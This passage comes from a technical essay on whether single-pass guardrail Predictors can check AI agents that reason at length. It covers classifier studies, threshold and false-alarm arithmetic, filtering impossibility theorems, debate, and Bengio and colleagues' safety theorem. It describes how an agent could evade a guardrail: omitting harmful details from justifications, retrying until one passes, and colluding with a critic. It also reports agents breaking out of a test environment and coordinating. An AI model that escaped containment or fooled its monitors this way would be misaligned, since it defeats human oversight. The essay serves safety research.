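| Recognising a known kind of harm | A chatbot's draft reply encourages a distressed user to hurt themselves | Little, because the network can weigh many clues at once |
| Foreseeing a short causal chain | An agent silences the alarm on a vaccine freezer on the night of a planned power cut | A few dependent steps |
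| Finding a flaw in long code or an unfamiliar protocol | A long update to a payment program charges customers twice if two messages arrive in an unusual order | Possibly thousands of steps |
| Seeing that harmless-looking actions add up to a plan | Over a month, an agent separately obtains a budget, a server account and control of its own activity logs | Depends on how the actions combine |

In the freezer example, the guardrail must connect the power cut, the silent alarm, the warm vaccines and the patients who receive them. A network with a few dozen layers has enough depth for these steps. If it fails, the more likely cause is that its training never combined similar facts, as in the earlier experiments on two-hop questions.

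Checking long code for flaws can take more sequential steps than a network's depth allows in a single pass. Many flaws follow familiar patterns, which a network could recognise in one pass. Others appear only when someone traces how the program's memory changes from one operation to the next, and no general shortcut is known for that. A single pass therefore can't reliably establish that a long program has no flaws.

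A series of actions is easier to assess if each one adds a small, separate risk, because a shallow network can add up a long list of risks. If later actions use what earlier ones obtained, the guardrail has to follow the links between them. This resembles finding a path through a graph, which for 1,000 actions could take about ten rounds, with each round doubling the length of path covered. The hardest case is when nobody knows what plan to look for, and the guardrail has to search through many possible ones.

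The guardrail also needs a record of past actions, which the 2026 design can include in the question. Even then, checking each action separately may not be enough, because many acceptable releases could add up to an unacceptable risk. Bengio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this and suggest sharing a total risk budget among the releases. If the rises in log-odds are additive, a budget of 0.5 over 100 releases allows 0.005 each. The guardrail would then have to detect a rise in risk from 0.1% to 0.1005%, which is probably far smaller than the Predictor's error.

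The same paper gives the example of a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users. It supposes that the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 important replies to each user, 10,000 in all. If 1% of possible Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10^−20,000. The paper presents this only as an illustration and does not rely on independence. But a lack of depth could easily cause the same mistake in every conversation. The paper's safety theorem concerns Predictors with hidden goals and does not cover mistakes like these, which come from too little data or computing power.

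### Safety classifiers with and without written reasoning

Existing safety classifiers, which decide whether a user's request or a chatbot's reply is harmful, provide the most direct evidence on the first kind of judgement. GuardReasoner, a classifier from 2025, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares two versions of the same small Llama model, trained on GuardReasoner's 127,465 examples with and without the written reasoning. The two versions had almost identical F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

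*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) found that written reasoning raised classifiers' overall accuracy but made them catch fewer harmful texts when each classifier's threshold was set to limit false alarms to at most 1% of harmless texts.

| Test | Measure | With written reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Na: same Llama model, 1.2 billion parameters | F1 score | 81.35 | 81.42 |
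| Na: same T5 model, 220 million parameters | F1 score | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| Na: reasoning classifier against a smaller single-pass network | Harm caught at 1% false alarms | 10.1% | 44.8% |
| Chegini and colleagues: fine-tuned Llama model, 8 billion parameters | Harm caught at 1% false alarms | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Chegini and colleagues: QwQ-32B, without fine-tuning | Harm caught at 1% false alarms | 16.8% | 30.6% |

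The likely reason is that written reasoning makes a classifier too confident. In one example from Chegini and colleagues, a model's estimate of the chance that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. When wrong verdicts get scores as extreme as correct ones, raising the threshold cannot separate them. Instructing QwQ-32B to call a text unsafe only if it was at least 90% certain raised the share of harm caught on one dataset from 21.5% to 40.1%, but direct answers still did better overall.

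The two studies disagree about whether reasoning improves overall accuracy. They used different measures and models of different sizes, so their results aren't strictly comparable. The results also aren't fully independent, because both studies used GuardReasoner's training data. In Na's comparison at a 1% false-alarm rate, the two classifiers also had different architectures, so the results from Chegini and colleagues are better evidence that reasoning itself caused the loss.

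Na also tested whether the written reasoning affects the verdict. Generating the reasoning several times and taking a majority vote changed only 5% of verdicts. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a similar figure, 2.5%, for text in a classifier that handles both text and images. Stable verdicts don't by themselves show that the reasoning is unnecessary, because useful reasoning should also give the same answer every time. Na found stronger evidence in the model's internal state, which indicated harm with a confidence of about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end.

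Written reasoning is also slow. According to *RealGuard* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner takes 792 milliseconds per verdict and has an F1 score of 81.0 on harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a classifier of the same size that answers directly, takes 29 milliseconds but scores only 68.8. The two were trained differently, so the gap in scores doesn't measure the value of reasoning. RealGuard scores 82.8 in 57 milliseconds by reasoning with internal numerical states instead of words. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a similar classifier that beat the written-reasoning classifier it learned from in six of nine tests. This hidden reasoning may still be sequential, so these results aren't evidence that a single pass is enough.

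Most of these tests involve recognizing familiar harms in short texts. Na's single-pass network matched GuardReasoner using only the first 512 tokens. Na suggests that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve the results, and expects reasoning to help with multi-step policies, rules that combine several conditions, and decisions that require looking something up.

None of these experiments had a model forecast the consequences of an action. In the closest test, Chegini and colleagues had models judge whether a source text supported an answer. On questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B caught 27% of unsupported answers without written reasoning and 71% with it, at a 1% false alarm rate. Averaging the two scores raised this to 79%. On some other datasets, direct answers did better. Evidence is also mixed on calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies.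 Chegini and colleagues cite Yoon and colleagues, who found that reasoning improved average calibration, and Mei and colleagues, who found that reasoning models often remained overconfident.

The case for judging familiar harms in a single pass is therefore good. The evidence for short causal chains is indirect and mixed, and these experiments did not test long code or plans spread over many actions.

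### What a threshold and abstention change

A guardrail needs an accurate estimate of the probability of harm only near its threshold. If the threshold is 1%, the scaffold blocks an action whether the probability is 20% or 60%, and releases it whether the probability is 0.001% or 0.01%. Near the threshold, the scaffold can leave a margin for error. If the Predictor's error is at most 0.3 percentage points, the scaffold can release only actions with an estimated risk below 0.7%. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues generalizes this argument, with a margin that grows with the Predictor's error.

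Deciding whether the probability of harm exceeds a threshold can still be hard, since even deciding whether a probability is above zero can be NP-hard. Abstention helps more, because the guardrail can block an action without working out whether it is harmful. A guardrail that blocks every action needs no reasoning, but it is useless. The drawback of a single-pass limit is therefore the number of harmless actions that the scaffold has to block because one pass can't establish that they are safe.

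This works only if the guardrail can detect when a case is too hard for it. If the Predictor confidently assigns a dangerous program a 0.01% risk, the guardrail won't block it. The 2026 paper argues that more training makes such overconfidence rarer, assuming that the Predictor converges on the correct probabilities. It also acknowledges that any actual Predictor may be overconfident on some questions. The scaffold can reduce this risk with fixed rules that don't depend on the Predictor. For example, it could block every program above a certain length unless another check approves it.

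### The price of false alarms

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A guardrail that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions stops about 10,000 of them. Reviewing those at two minutes each would take a person about 333 hours.

The next table applies the rates that Chegini and colleagues measured for the fine-tuned Llama model to this example, on the assumption that the harmful actions are as easy to recognise as those in the benchmarks. That assumption would not hold for a system that can out-reason its guardrail.

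| Setting | Harmful actions stopped, out of 10 | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, 1% false alarms | 4.0 | 10,000 |
| Written reasoning, 1% false alarms | 1.4 | 10,000 |
| Written reasoning, 5% false alarms | 4.6 | 50,000 |
| Written reasoning, default threshold | 7.7 | 153,000 |

Even in the first row, only about one alarm in 2,500 is correct. A well-calibrated Predictor would therefore give a typical flagged action a risk of about 0.04%, and a threshold of 1% would let most such actions through. The designers would need a much lower threshold to stop them, which may be sensible for a catastrophic harm but hardly for a minor one, such as a rude email.

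### A fast screen and a slower check

A common way to reduce computing time and delays is to screen every action with a fast check and run a slower check only on those it flags. Suppose the screen takes 29 milliseconds per action and the slower check 792 milliseconds, as for the two classifiers above. Running the slower check on all 1,000,000 actions would take 220 hours of computing time. Screening them all and running the slower check on the 10,000 flagged ones would take about 10 hours. About 99% of harmless actions would wait only 29 milliseconds.

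Suppose also that the slower check releases 90% of the harmless actions it receives and stops 90% of the harmful ones. The number of harmless actions stopped would fall from 10,000 to 1,000. But the slower check only receives actions that the screen flags, so if the screen flagged only four of the ten harmful actions, the two stages together would stop fewer than four.

The screen should therefore flag more actions than the final decision will block. If it flagged 10% of harmless actions and nine of the ten harmful ones, the slower check would receive about 100,000 actions, and the whole process would take about 30 hours. Together, the two stages would block about eight harmful actions and 10,000 harmless ones. A single-pass guardrail at the rates in the table would block as many harmless actions but only four harmful ones.

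These figures assume that the slower check does as well on the cases the screen got wrong as on other cases. Written reasoning may not, since Chegini and colleagues found that models became steadily more confident in their false alarms as they reasoned. A check that adds new information, such as running a program in an isolated test environment, is more likely to correct the screen's mistakes.

If the Predictor does the slower check by writing out its reasoning or reading statements from the Explainer, the check breaks the single-pass limit. To keep the limit, the scaffold would have to pass the flagged cases to a person or a separate testing tool, or block them all. In the first example, blocking them all would stop an extra 9,000 harmless actions per million, just under 1%, which would be acceptable for many uses. With the more sensitive screen, it would stop an extra 90,000, or 9%.

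Long code and plans spread over many actions take even more computation to check, because a single pass may not be enough to identify which cases need a closer look. The scaffold would have to select them by simple features, such as the length of a program or the permissions it requests. For an agent that mainly writes software, this rule could flag most of its work.

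## Can a single-pass guardrail check a system that reasons for longer?

Bengio and colleagues (2025) require a guardrail to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, because that AI might otherwise find ways around it. They don't specify how to compare the two. If capability means knowledge, a single-pass guardrail can meet the condition by using the same network as the guarded system, or a larger one. If it also means the ability to work things out, the guardrail will usually fall short of a system that reasons at length, even if both use the same network.

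An agent that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it proposes an action can use up to 10,000 passes in sequence, while the guardrail has one. Designers could give the guardrail more layers, but that means training a new network, whereas the agent can double its depth by writing for twice as long. AlphaGo Zero gained 2,130 Elo points from search, which gives some idea of how much the difference can matter. A player that far behind can expect to score about one point in 200,000 games.

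A guardrail only has to recognise an agent's harmful actions, though, which may be easier than devising them. Bengio and colleagues write that more research is needed to tell whether a guardrail could guarantee safety, especially if a powerful agent hides its goals or behaviour. They describe the guardrail as an additional line of defence.

### What the filtering theorems prove

Ball, Gluch and colleagues argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that filters outside an untrusted model cannot make it safe in general. One of their theorems, about filters that read prompts, says that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The proof assumes that certain computations need many steps in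 sequence, however many processors are available. A single-pass guardrail for a model that reasons at length is this kind of fast filter, even if many passes run in parallel.

The theorem about filters that read the model's answers is stronger. It proves that some models can give harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell apart from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Letting the guardrail write a chain of thought would therefore not remove this limit.

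Ball and colleagues apply the results directly to the Scientist AI. If the guardrail is weaker than the agent, it cannot reliably block every harmful prompt. If the two are equally capable, Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent, since the guardrail would probably cost about as much to run. Part of the answer is that the guardrail's designers may not get to decide whether anyone uses the agent, because Bengio and colleagues expect other developers to build powerful agents despite the risks.

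These worst-case theorems prove that there are models no such filter can make safe, though Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they do not estimate how many harmful actions a guardrail would miss in ordinary use. Many practical cases may be far easier than the worst one, as with inference in Bayesian networks. Ball and colleagues also note that a filter for answers is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

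The theorems matter more if the guarded system, or its user, is looking for weaknesses, because a low average error rate offers little protection when someone can search for the cases the guardrail gets wrong. Ball and colleagues give the example of a 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, which are programs that control digital money. The attackers stole more than $60 million using a flaw that had once looked purely theoretical.

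A guardrail can still refuse, because the theorems only cover filters that accept most harmless prompts. If a filter accepts 99% of harmless prompts and can't tell harmful ones apart from them, it also accepts about 99% of the harmful ones. Estimating probabilities doesn't solve this. If one in 1,000 indistinguishable actions is harmful, the best available estimate of the probability of harm is 0.1% for each, and the scaffold has to release them all or block them all.

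### Checking can be easier than finding

A hard Sudoku may take a long series of dependent deductions to solve, but a checker can look at all 27 rows, columns and boxes of the finished grid at once, however long the solution took to find.

A written record of the steps can make even a strictly serial calculation easy to check. Rule 110 has no known general shortcut, but if another system supplies all the rows, the checker only has to compare each cell with three cells in the row above. For 1,000 rows of 1,000 cells, that is about a million small comparisons, which a shallow circuit can make in parallel. A single-pass guardrail could in principle do the same without writing any intermediate text, because the guarded system has already done the serial work and the guardrail reads the record as part of its input.

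The guardrail must then read a very long record almost without error. If each comparison had a 99.9999% chance of being correct, with independent errors, the guardrail would make all one million comparisons without a mistake only about 37% of the time. When the steps are exact, as in a calculation or a machine-checked proof, ordinary code in the scaffold is a far better checker than a neural network.

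The main weakness of this reply is that safety is usually harder to check than success. One input that makes a payment program charge a customer twice proves that the program has a flaw, but proving that it has no flaws requires ruling out every input. If the program has 300 yes-or-no settings, there are 2^300 combinations to rule out. Most theorists think that some claims that no bad case exists have no short, easily checked proof. An agent could therefore prove that its plan achieves the stated goal while the guardrail still had to search for harm. Ball and colleagues go further and argue that sometimes the only way to judge an action's harm is to carry it out.

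### A short justification, with refusal as the default

Designers could require the guarded system to argue in a few steps that each action is safe, and block the action unless the argument passes. The guardrail would then have less searching to do, but it would still have to judge whether each step is true, whether the steps support the conclusion, and whether the argument covers everything the action does.

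The first of these tasks suits parallel passes. Bengio and colleagues explain that the probability of a chain of statements is the product of each statement's probability, given that the earlier ones are true. The scaffold has the whole argument in advance, so it can ask about every statement at once. But longer arguments require greater accuracy at each step. If an argument has 20 steps and each has a 99% probability given the earlier ones, the probability that all are true is about 82%. To reach 99% overall, the average step needs about 99.95%. An argument with 1,000 steps needs about 99.999% per step, so only short justifications are likely to be useful.

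The Predictor also should not assume that the agent's statements are true. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, if an agent says that a backup exists, the input would record that the agent said so, and the Predictor would separately estimate the probability that the backup exists. This format should also make it harder for an agent to influence the guardrail by putting instructions in its justification, because they would appear only as something the agent wrote. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection and leave a fuller study to future work.

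Omissions are harder to handle. Suppose an agent wants to move a hospital's patient records to a new server. It correctly argues that a backup exists, that the new server is encrypted and that the move will happen at night. It doesn't mention that its script also leaves an old administrator account active, which another script could use a week later. Every step of the argument is true, so the guardrail has to find the problem in the script itself, which requires the search that the justification was supposed to replace.

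An agent could also try many justifications until one passes. If the guardrail wrongly accepts one in 1,000 arguments for a harmful action, and the errors are independent, an agent with 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting one accepted. The scaffold can limit attempts, but an agent that can predict the guardrail's verdicts could test arguments in its own reasoning and submit only one it expects to pass. In his September 2026 blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes systems trained by trial and error as searching approximately for the actions most likely to achieve their goals, and expects larger models with longer training to search better.

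A Predictor limited to one pass may not detect an inconsistency between distant steps in an outside agent's justification. A possible counterargument comes from the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, which claims that a chain of reasoning cannot easily be plausible at every step and still reach a harmful conclusion, because training penalises probabilities that are inconsistent with one another. But this claim concerns statements that the system's own Explainer proposes and the Predictor evaluates, and an outside agent's justification has not gone through that training.

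### Two systems that argue

Debate adds a second system that looks for faults in the first one's arguments. Bengio and colleagues suggest that another AI could question a Scientist AI about the justification for each of its arguments, citing Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) among others.

A debate can reduce the judge's work. For example, suppose two systems give different results for a program that runs for a million steps. The scaffold prompts both for the contents of the program's memory after 500,000 steps. If their answers match, the disagreement arises in the second half; otherwise, it arises in the first. The scaffold then repeats this at the middle of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, only one step is in dispute, and the judge just has to check that step.

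Ordinary code could do this final check on a program. For an argument about the world, a single-pass guardrail would have to judge the last disputed claim, such as whether a certain valve closes when the power fails. It could probably do this if its training covered similar equipment.

In a debate, however, the critic has to do the long reasoning that the guardrail can't. If the critic overlooks the harm, the guardrail has no dispute to judge. The whole system therefore still needs serial reasoning, and its safety depends on the critic as well as the Predictor.

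A critic that is as capable as the guarded agent may also be as hard to trust. Bengio argues that it is rational for reward-seeking agents to collaborate when their goals overlap. If the critic and the guarded agent both benefited from an action being approved, the critic would have little reason to expose the action's risks. Designers could reward the critic for finding real faults, but they would then need a way to determine which faults are real.

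Some arguments are also wrong without any step being clearly wrong. If a plan involves 100 small risks and the agent understates each by a fifth, the total is a fifth too low. A critic may know the total is too low, but a guardrail that sees only one of the estimates could accept it as reasonable. The halving method works well for programs because two different records of an exact calculation must differ at a specific step.

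### What the 2026 safety theorem covers

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues proves a theorem about a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that systematically underestimates harm. Training involves chance, so repeated runs would produce different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. They group Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the correct posterior. The theorem is then:

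Probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. C is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either quantity in practice, so the theorem is only as convincing as the reasons for thinking both are small.

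They argue that R is small because serious harms require many coordinated errors. For instance, a Predictor would have to underestimate the risk on many related questions to help an AI escape human oversight, and very few possible patterns of error would do that. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, so nothing directly steers it towards the dangerous patterns.

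The paper excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also excludes deliberate misuse and adversarial queries, which are inputs designed to make the system fail. A guarded agent that looks for actions its guardrail will misjudge is effectively a source of adversarial queries, so the theorem offers little assurance against it.

### Errors that share a cause

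A single-pass limit would cause errors of the excluded kind. They would come from too little computation rather than deception, but they might cluster on the same long-range harms and could then do as much damage as coordinated errors. The 2026 paper neither states nor tests this inference, which follows from the theory of serial depth.

Suppose that 10,000 software updates look alike to every single-pass Predictor, and that five of them contain a flaw that appears only after thousands of dependent steps. Such a Predictor can do no better than estimate a 0.05% risk for each update. These estimates are calibrated on average, but a scaffold that blocks only updates with an estimated risk above 1% would release all five flawed ones. If an agent later learned to propose only updates with such flaws, the estimate would stay at 0.05% while the true risk approached 100%.

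Using several guardrails would help only if they made different mistakes. Five guardrails that each miss 10% of harmful actions independently would all miss the same one only once in 100,000 cases. But if they all miss the same 10% because none has enough depth, using five is no better than using one. Averaging several passes of one Predictor has the same problem.

Clustering would also weaken the case for a small R. In some bands, nearly every Predictor might miss the same harms, so R could be close to 1 and the theorem's bound would be useless. In the mental-health chatbot example, if a single weakness caused all 10,000 mistakes and 1% of Predictors had it, the chance of a Predictor making all of them would be 1% instead of 10^−20,000. If the weakness came from a limit shared by every Predictor, the chance could be close to 100%.

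Bengio and colleagues recognise a related problem in the appendix to their paper. The more detailed bound there gets weaker if the errors that matter for harm have little effect on the training loss. This could easily be true of errors about rare, long-range harms. If such cases made up one in 100,000 training questions, a Predictor could misjudge all of them and its average loss would barely change. The paper does require training to give substantial weight to safety questions. This might teach the network useful shortcuts for some long-range harms, but it can't give the network more layers.

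The paper also has a simpler argument that doesn't depend on C or R. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the correct posterior, and the guarded system should become as safe as one that used the exact probabilities. In this argument, the Predictor includes averaging over the Explainer's statements. Without that averaging, a Predictor with a fixed number of layers could not be expected to approach the posterior on questions that need more depth, however long it trained.

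One harm can be spread over the actions of several agents. In July 2026, for example, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident, and Bengio cites that investigation in his post on agents that escaped containment and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

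A guardrail that judged each action separately would have had several chances to stop the agents. But if the plan was visible only in the connections between actions, the guardrail could have missed every chance for the same reason. Detecting some of the warning signs required no forecast. For example, a fixed rule against leaving the test environment would have covered the escape, whatever the agents did next.

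Researchers could learn how serious the clustering is by training several single-pass Predictors from different starting points and testing them on harms that take a known number of steps to foresee. If the Predictors increasingly missed the same cases as the number of steps rose, this would support the inference. Bengio and colleagues propose a similar test of their theorem, searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if researchers found none.

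### Reducing the guarded system's advantage

If the guardrail cannot match the agent's reasoning, designers can restrict the agent instead. Bengio and colleagues (2025) mention limiting an AI to one field of expertise, a smaller range of actions and short-term planning. They also suggest that stronger guarantees for general agents would require constraints on how developers build them.

Such limits would make some agents much easier to check. If an agent can only reorder stock for one warehouse and every order can be cancelled within a day, most of the possible harms are a few steps away. But an agent with a short planning horizon could still spend 10,000 tokens working out a single action whose harmful effect was hard to see. The designers might therefore have to limit the length of its reasoning as well, which would make it less useful for difficult work.

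Slow reasoning could also happen before the agent is deployed. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI during an agent's training to generate stress tests and flag dangerous edge cases. This search could take hours because nobody would be waiting for an immediate verdict. Its findings could then be used to train a single-pass guardrail, much as Stockfish's evaluations were used to train the chess transformer. The guardrail would then be more likely to recognise harms similar to those the search found. An agent that reasoned for longer in use than the search did in training could still find other kinds of harm.

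## Does ranking hypotheses need long reasoning?

A guardrail's estimates of harm and the system's help to scientists both depend on which explanations of the world the system considers likely. To weigh explanations, the system has to invent them, work out what each one predicts, and compare the predictions with the evidence. A detective, for example, thinks of a new suspect, works out where that person must have been at nine o'clock if guilty, and compares this with what witnesses saw. Limiting the system to a single pass affects each of these three tasks differently.

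### Inventing, deriving and comparing

In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues weight theories by a standard rule of probability:

posterior weight is proportional to prior × likelihood

A theory's prior is its weight before the evidence comes in. It falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down, so simpler theories start with more weight. The likelihood is the probability that the theory gives to the evidence. Suppose theory B takes three more bits to write than theory A, and each extra bit halves the prior. B then starts with an eighth of A's weight. If B makes the evidence 21 times as probable as A does, B ends up with 21/8, or about 2.6, times A's weight.

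Most of this calculation takes few steps. A program can count the bits in a written theory, multiply its prior by its likelihood, and do the same for thousands of other theories at once. When a theory does need long reasoning, it is mostly to work out the likelihood, which requires deriving what the theory predicts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Go, whose rules fit on one page of code although perfect play is far beyond any computer. The laws of physics are similarly short, but exact predictions about molecules are intractable. Other hypotheses, such as possible readings of a safety rule, need hardly any derivation.

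The depth of reasoning needed also depends on the evidence. A program can easily test a theory of how a disease spreads against complete daily records, just as it can check a full record of Rule 110. If it has only the case counts for the first and last days of the year, it may have to calculate all the days in between.

The single-pass limit covers only the Predictor's answers, so the system isn't restricted to choosing among existing theories. The Explainer can write a new theory in advance, which is a sequential process because each token depends on the ones before. The Predictor can then estimate the theory's probability in one pass, as it would for a theory from a textbook.

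Inventing good theories also requires a search that may never be complete. Bengio and colleagues compare it to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where each place is a theory and its altitude is the theory's probability. Nobody can be sure of having found the highest peak without visiting every place. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories, so that it at least considers those. The Predictor would still have to do the deriving and comparing.

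### A bias towards theories that are cheap to compute

Limited computation can distort how a system ranks hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues explain that detailed theories often give a high probability to only a few possible outcomes. A system that can't work out which outcomes those are will underestimate how likely the theory made what actually happened, and will give the theory too little weight.

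The paper's example is quantum physics. Its equations can in principle predict the properties of molecules, but for larger molecules the calculations require too much computation. The system would then give more weight to chemical theories, which are less general and less exact but need less computation. For still larger systems, it would favor biological concepts for the same reason.

Bengio and colleagues consider this preference partly reasonable because a theory that needs little computation can work well within a certain domain. They also expect it to count against theories that need extra computation without explaining the data any better, including theories with hidden agendas. Preferring chemistry does little harm because chemistry approximates quantum physics, and the two mostly agree where chemists use it. The danger is greater when the theory that needs less computation is a rival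 that makes different predictions outside the domain where it works well.

Suppose ten experiments each have a yes-or-no result, and each comes out the way both theories favour. Theory A gives each result a probability of 70%, which is easy to see. Theory B gives each one 95%, but working this out takes a long calculation. The Predictor can't complete the calculation in a single pass, so it assigns each result 50% under Theory B. The table assumes the results are independent under each theory.

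| Theory | Probability of each result | Probability of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 2.8% |
| B, properly worked out | 95% | 59.9% |
| B, in a single pass | 50% | 0.1% |

The true likelihood ratio is about 21 to 1 for B, but the single-pass ratio is about 29 to 1 for A. With equal priors, B's posterior probability should be about 95%, but the single-pass Predictor gives it about 3%. More evidence makes the mistake worse. After 20 such results, the true ratio would be about 449 to 1 for B, and the single-pass ratio about 837 to 1 for A.

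This would also affect a guardrail. If the risk of an action is 0.1% under A and 5% under B, the correct weighted average is about 4.8%. With the single-pass weights it is about 0.26%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold would allow the action.

The size of the error depends on how the Predictor represents its uncertainty about B's predictions. Suppose one unfinished calculation determines what B predicts for all ten experiments. The Predictor might then assign equal probability to B giving every result 95% and to B giving every result 5%. Each result on its own would still have a probability of 50%, but the probability of all ten would be about 30%, and B would lead A by about 11 to 1. Multiplying ten separate estimates of 50% treats one unknown as ten. If each experiment needs its own long calculation, though, the unknowns are separate and this correction doesn't help.

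The Predictor could also return a range. If the probability of each result under B could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 29 to 1 for A to 35 to 1 for B, so the system can't yet rank them. Bengio and colleagues call this computational uncertainty, because more computation would reduce it without any new data. As with the guardrail, returning a range only works if the network can detect that it hasn't finished the calculation.

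### Predicting results in one pass

Several studies have tested how well language models predict research results, which is close to estimating a likelihood. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence about single passes. Its test, BrainBench, uses abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each of 200 abstracts, neuroscientists wrote a second version that changed the results but kept the background and methods. For example, they might change "decreases" to "increases" wherever the finding appeared.

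The researchers ran both versions through each model without having it generate any text. They measured the model's perplexity on each version, which is lower when the model predicts the text better, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. This takes one pass per version, and the two passes are independent. The models were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. Restricting the human answers to the 20% with the highest self-rated expertise on each item raised their accuracy only to 66.2%. The models tended to be right more often when the difference in perplexity was larger.

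*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) covers a harder task. The model was given two ideas for solving a problem in AI research, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training, and had to predict which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and added an agent that searched for and summarised related papers. They asked about each pair in both orders and counted the model as right only if it answered correctly both times. On 1,585 new pairs, it was right 77% of the time. Without the training, it did no better than chance, and neither did reasoning models such as o3.

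When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 only on which idea had won, it reached 77.0%, but when they trained it to reason in writing first, it reached only about 48%. This is weak evidence against reasoning in general, because the model had produced its own training examples. Wen and colleagues suspect that much of the reasoning in them was unsound, since the untrained model was close to guessing. The whole system also took several rounds to search for papers before the final judgement.

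*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller models trained on a similar task in language processing can match or beat frontier models. It warns that the leaderboards it took results from may contain errors.

Results are much worse in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Some questions were multiple-choice, and others asked for a number or a description of the result. The 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, while human experts answered about 20% correctly.

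The experts knew much better than the models which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20% however predictable they rated the result. Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence, whereas Luo and colleagues measured it from the models' internal probabilities, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with BrainBench. Luo and colleagues note that asking in words can give less reliable judgements. A Predictor would learn to return probabilities, so neither test measures exactly what it would do.

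Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, compared how much reasoning and relevant knowledge help models predict the effect of training changes on a small language model's performance. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and actual orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved its correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648. Giving it the records of earlier experiments at the lowest setting raised the correlation to 0.892. Even the lowest setting allows some written reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would do without any.

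| Test | Models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues: choose the real neuroscience abstract | 81.4% | 63.4% for human experts |
| Wen and colleagues: choose the better of two AI research ideas, 45 pairs | 64.4% | 48.9% for a majority vote of five experts |
| Sehwag and colleagues: predict results in the natural sciences | 14–26% | About 20% for human experts |
| Wang and colleagues: rank 160 changes to a training recipe, with past records | Correlation of 0.90 | 0.78 for a simple method based on the most similar past experiments |

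The percentages are not comparable across rows, because guessing would score 50% on BrainBench but much less on a question that asks for a number. Wen and colleagues' comparison with experts is also small, with 29 correct answers against 22. The researchers used the same answers to pick out the best expert on each topic afterwards, and these experts scored 60%.

### Inference or familiarity?

A model could do well on such tests by remembering the results, recognising what results in a field usually look like, or working out what the particular experiment should show. Luo and colleagues found little sign of memorisation. The models were no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, even though drafts of the early ones were more likely to be in the training data. A small model that the researchers trained from scratch, without the test abstracts or any preprints, also beat the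 human experts.

The models evidently connected each study's results to its methods and background. They did much worse when they were given only the sentences that differed between the two versions. They also did worse when the researchers mixed in sentences from other studies in the same subfield.

That connection may still mostly involve recognising patterns. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed scientific text also did very well on BrainBench. In reversed text, each study's conclusions come before its methods, so following the argument in its normal order can't be essential. Wen and colleagues consider BrainBench easy, partly because even a small fine-tuned model scores above 80%. Luo and colleagues suspect that neuroscience results depend on many noisy, overlapping signals, so a chain of thought would not help. They did not test this, and they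 expect their method to work less well in fields that depend on deduction, such as mathematics.

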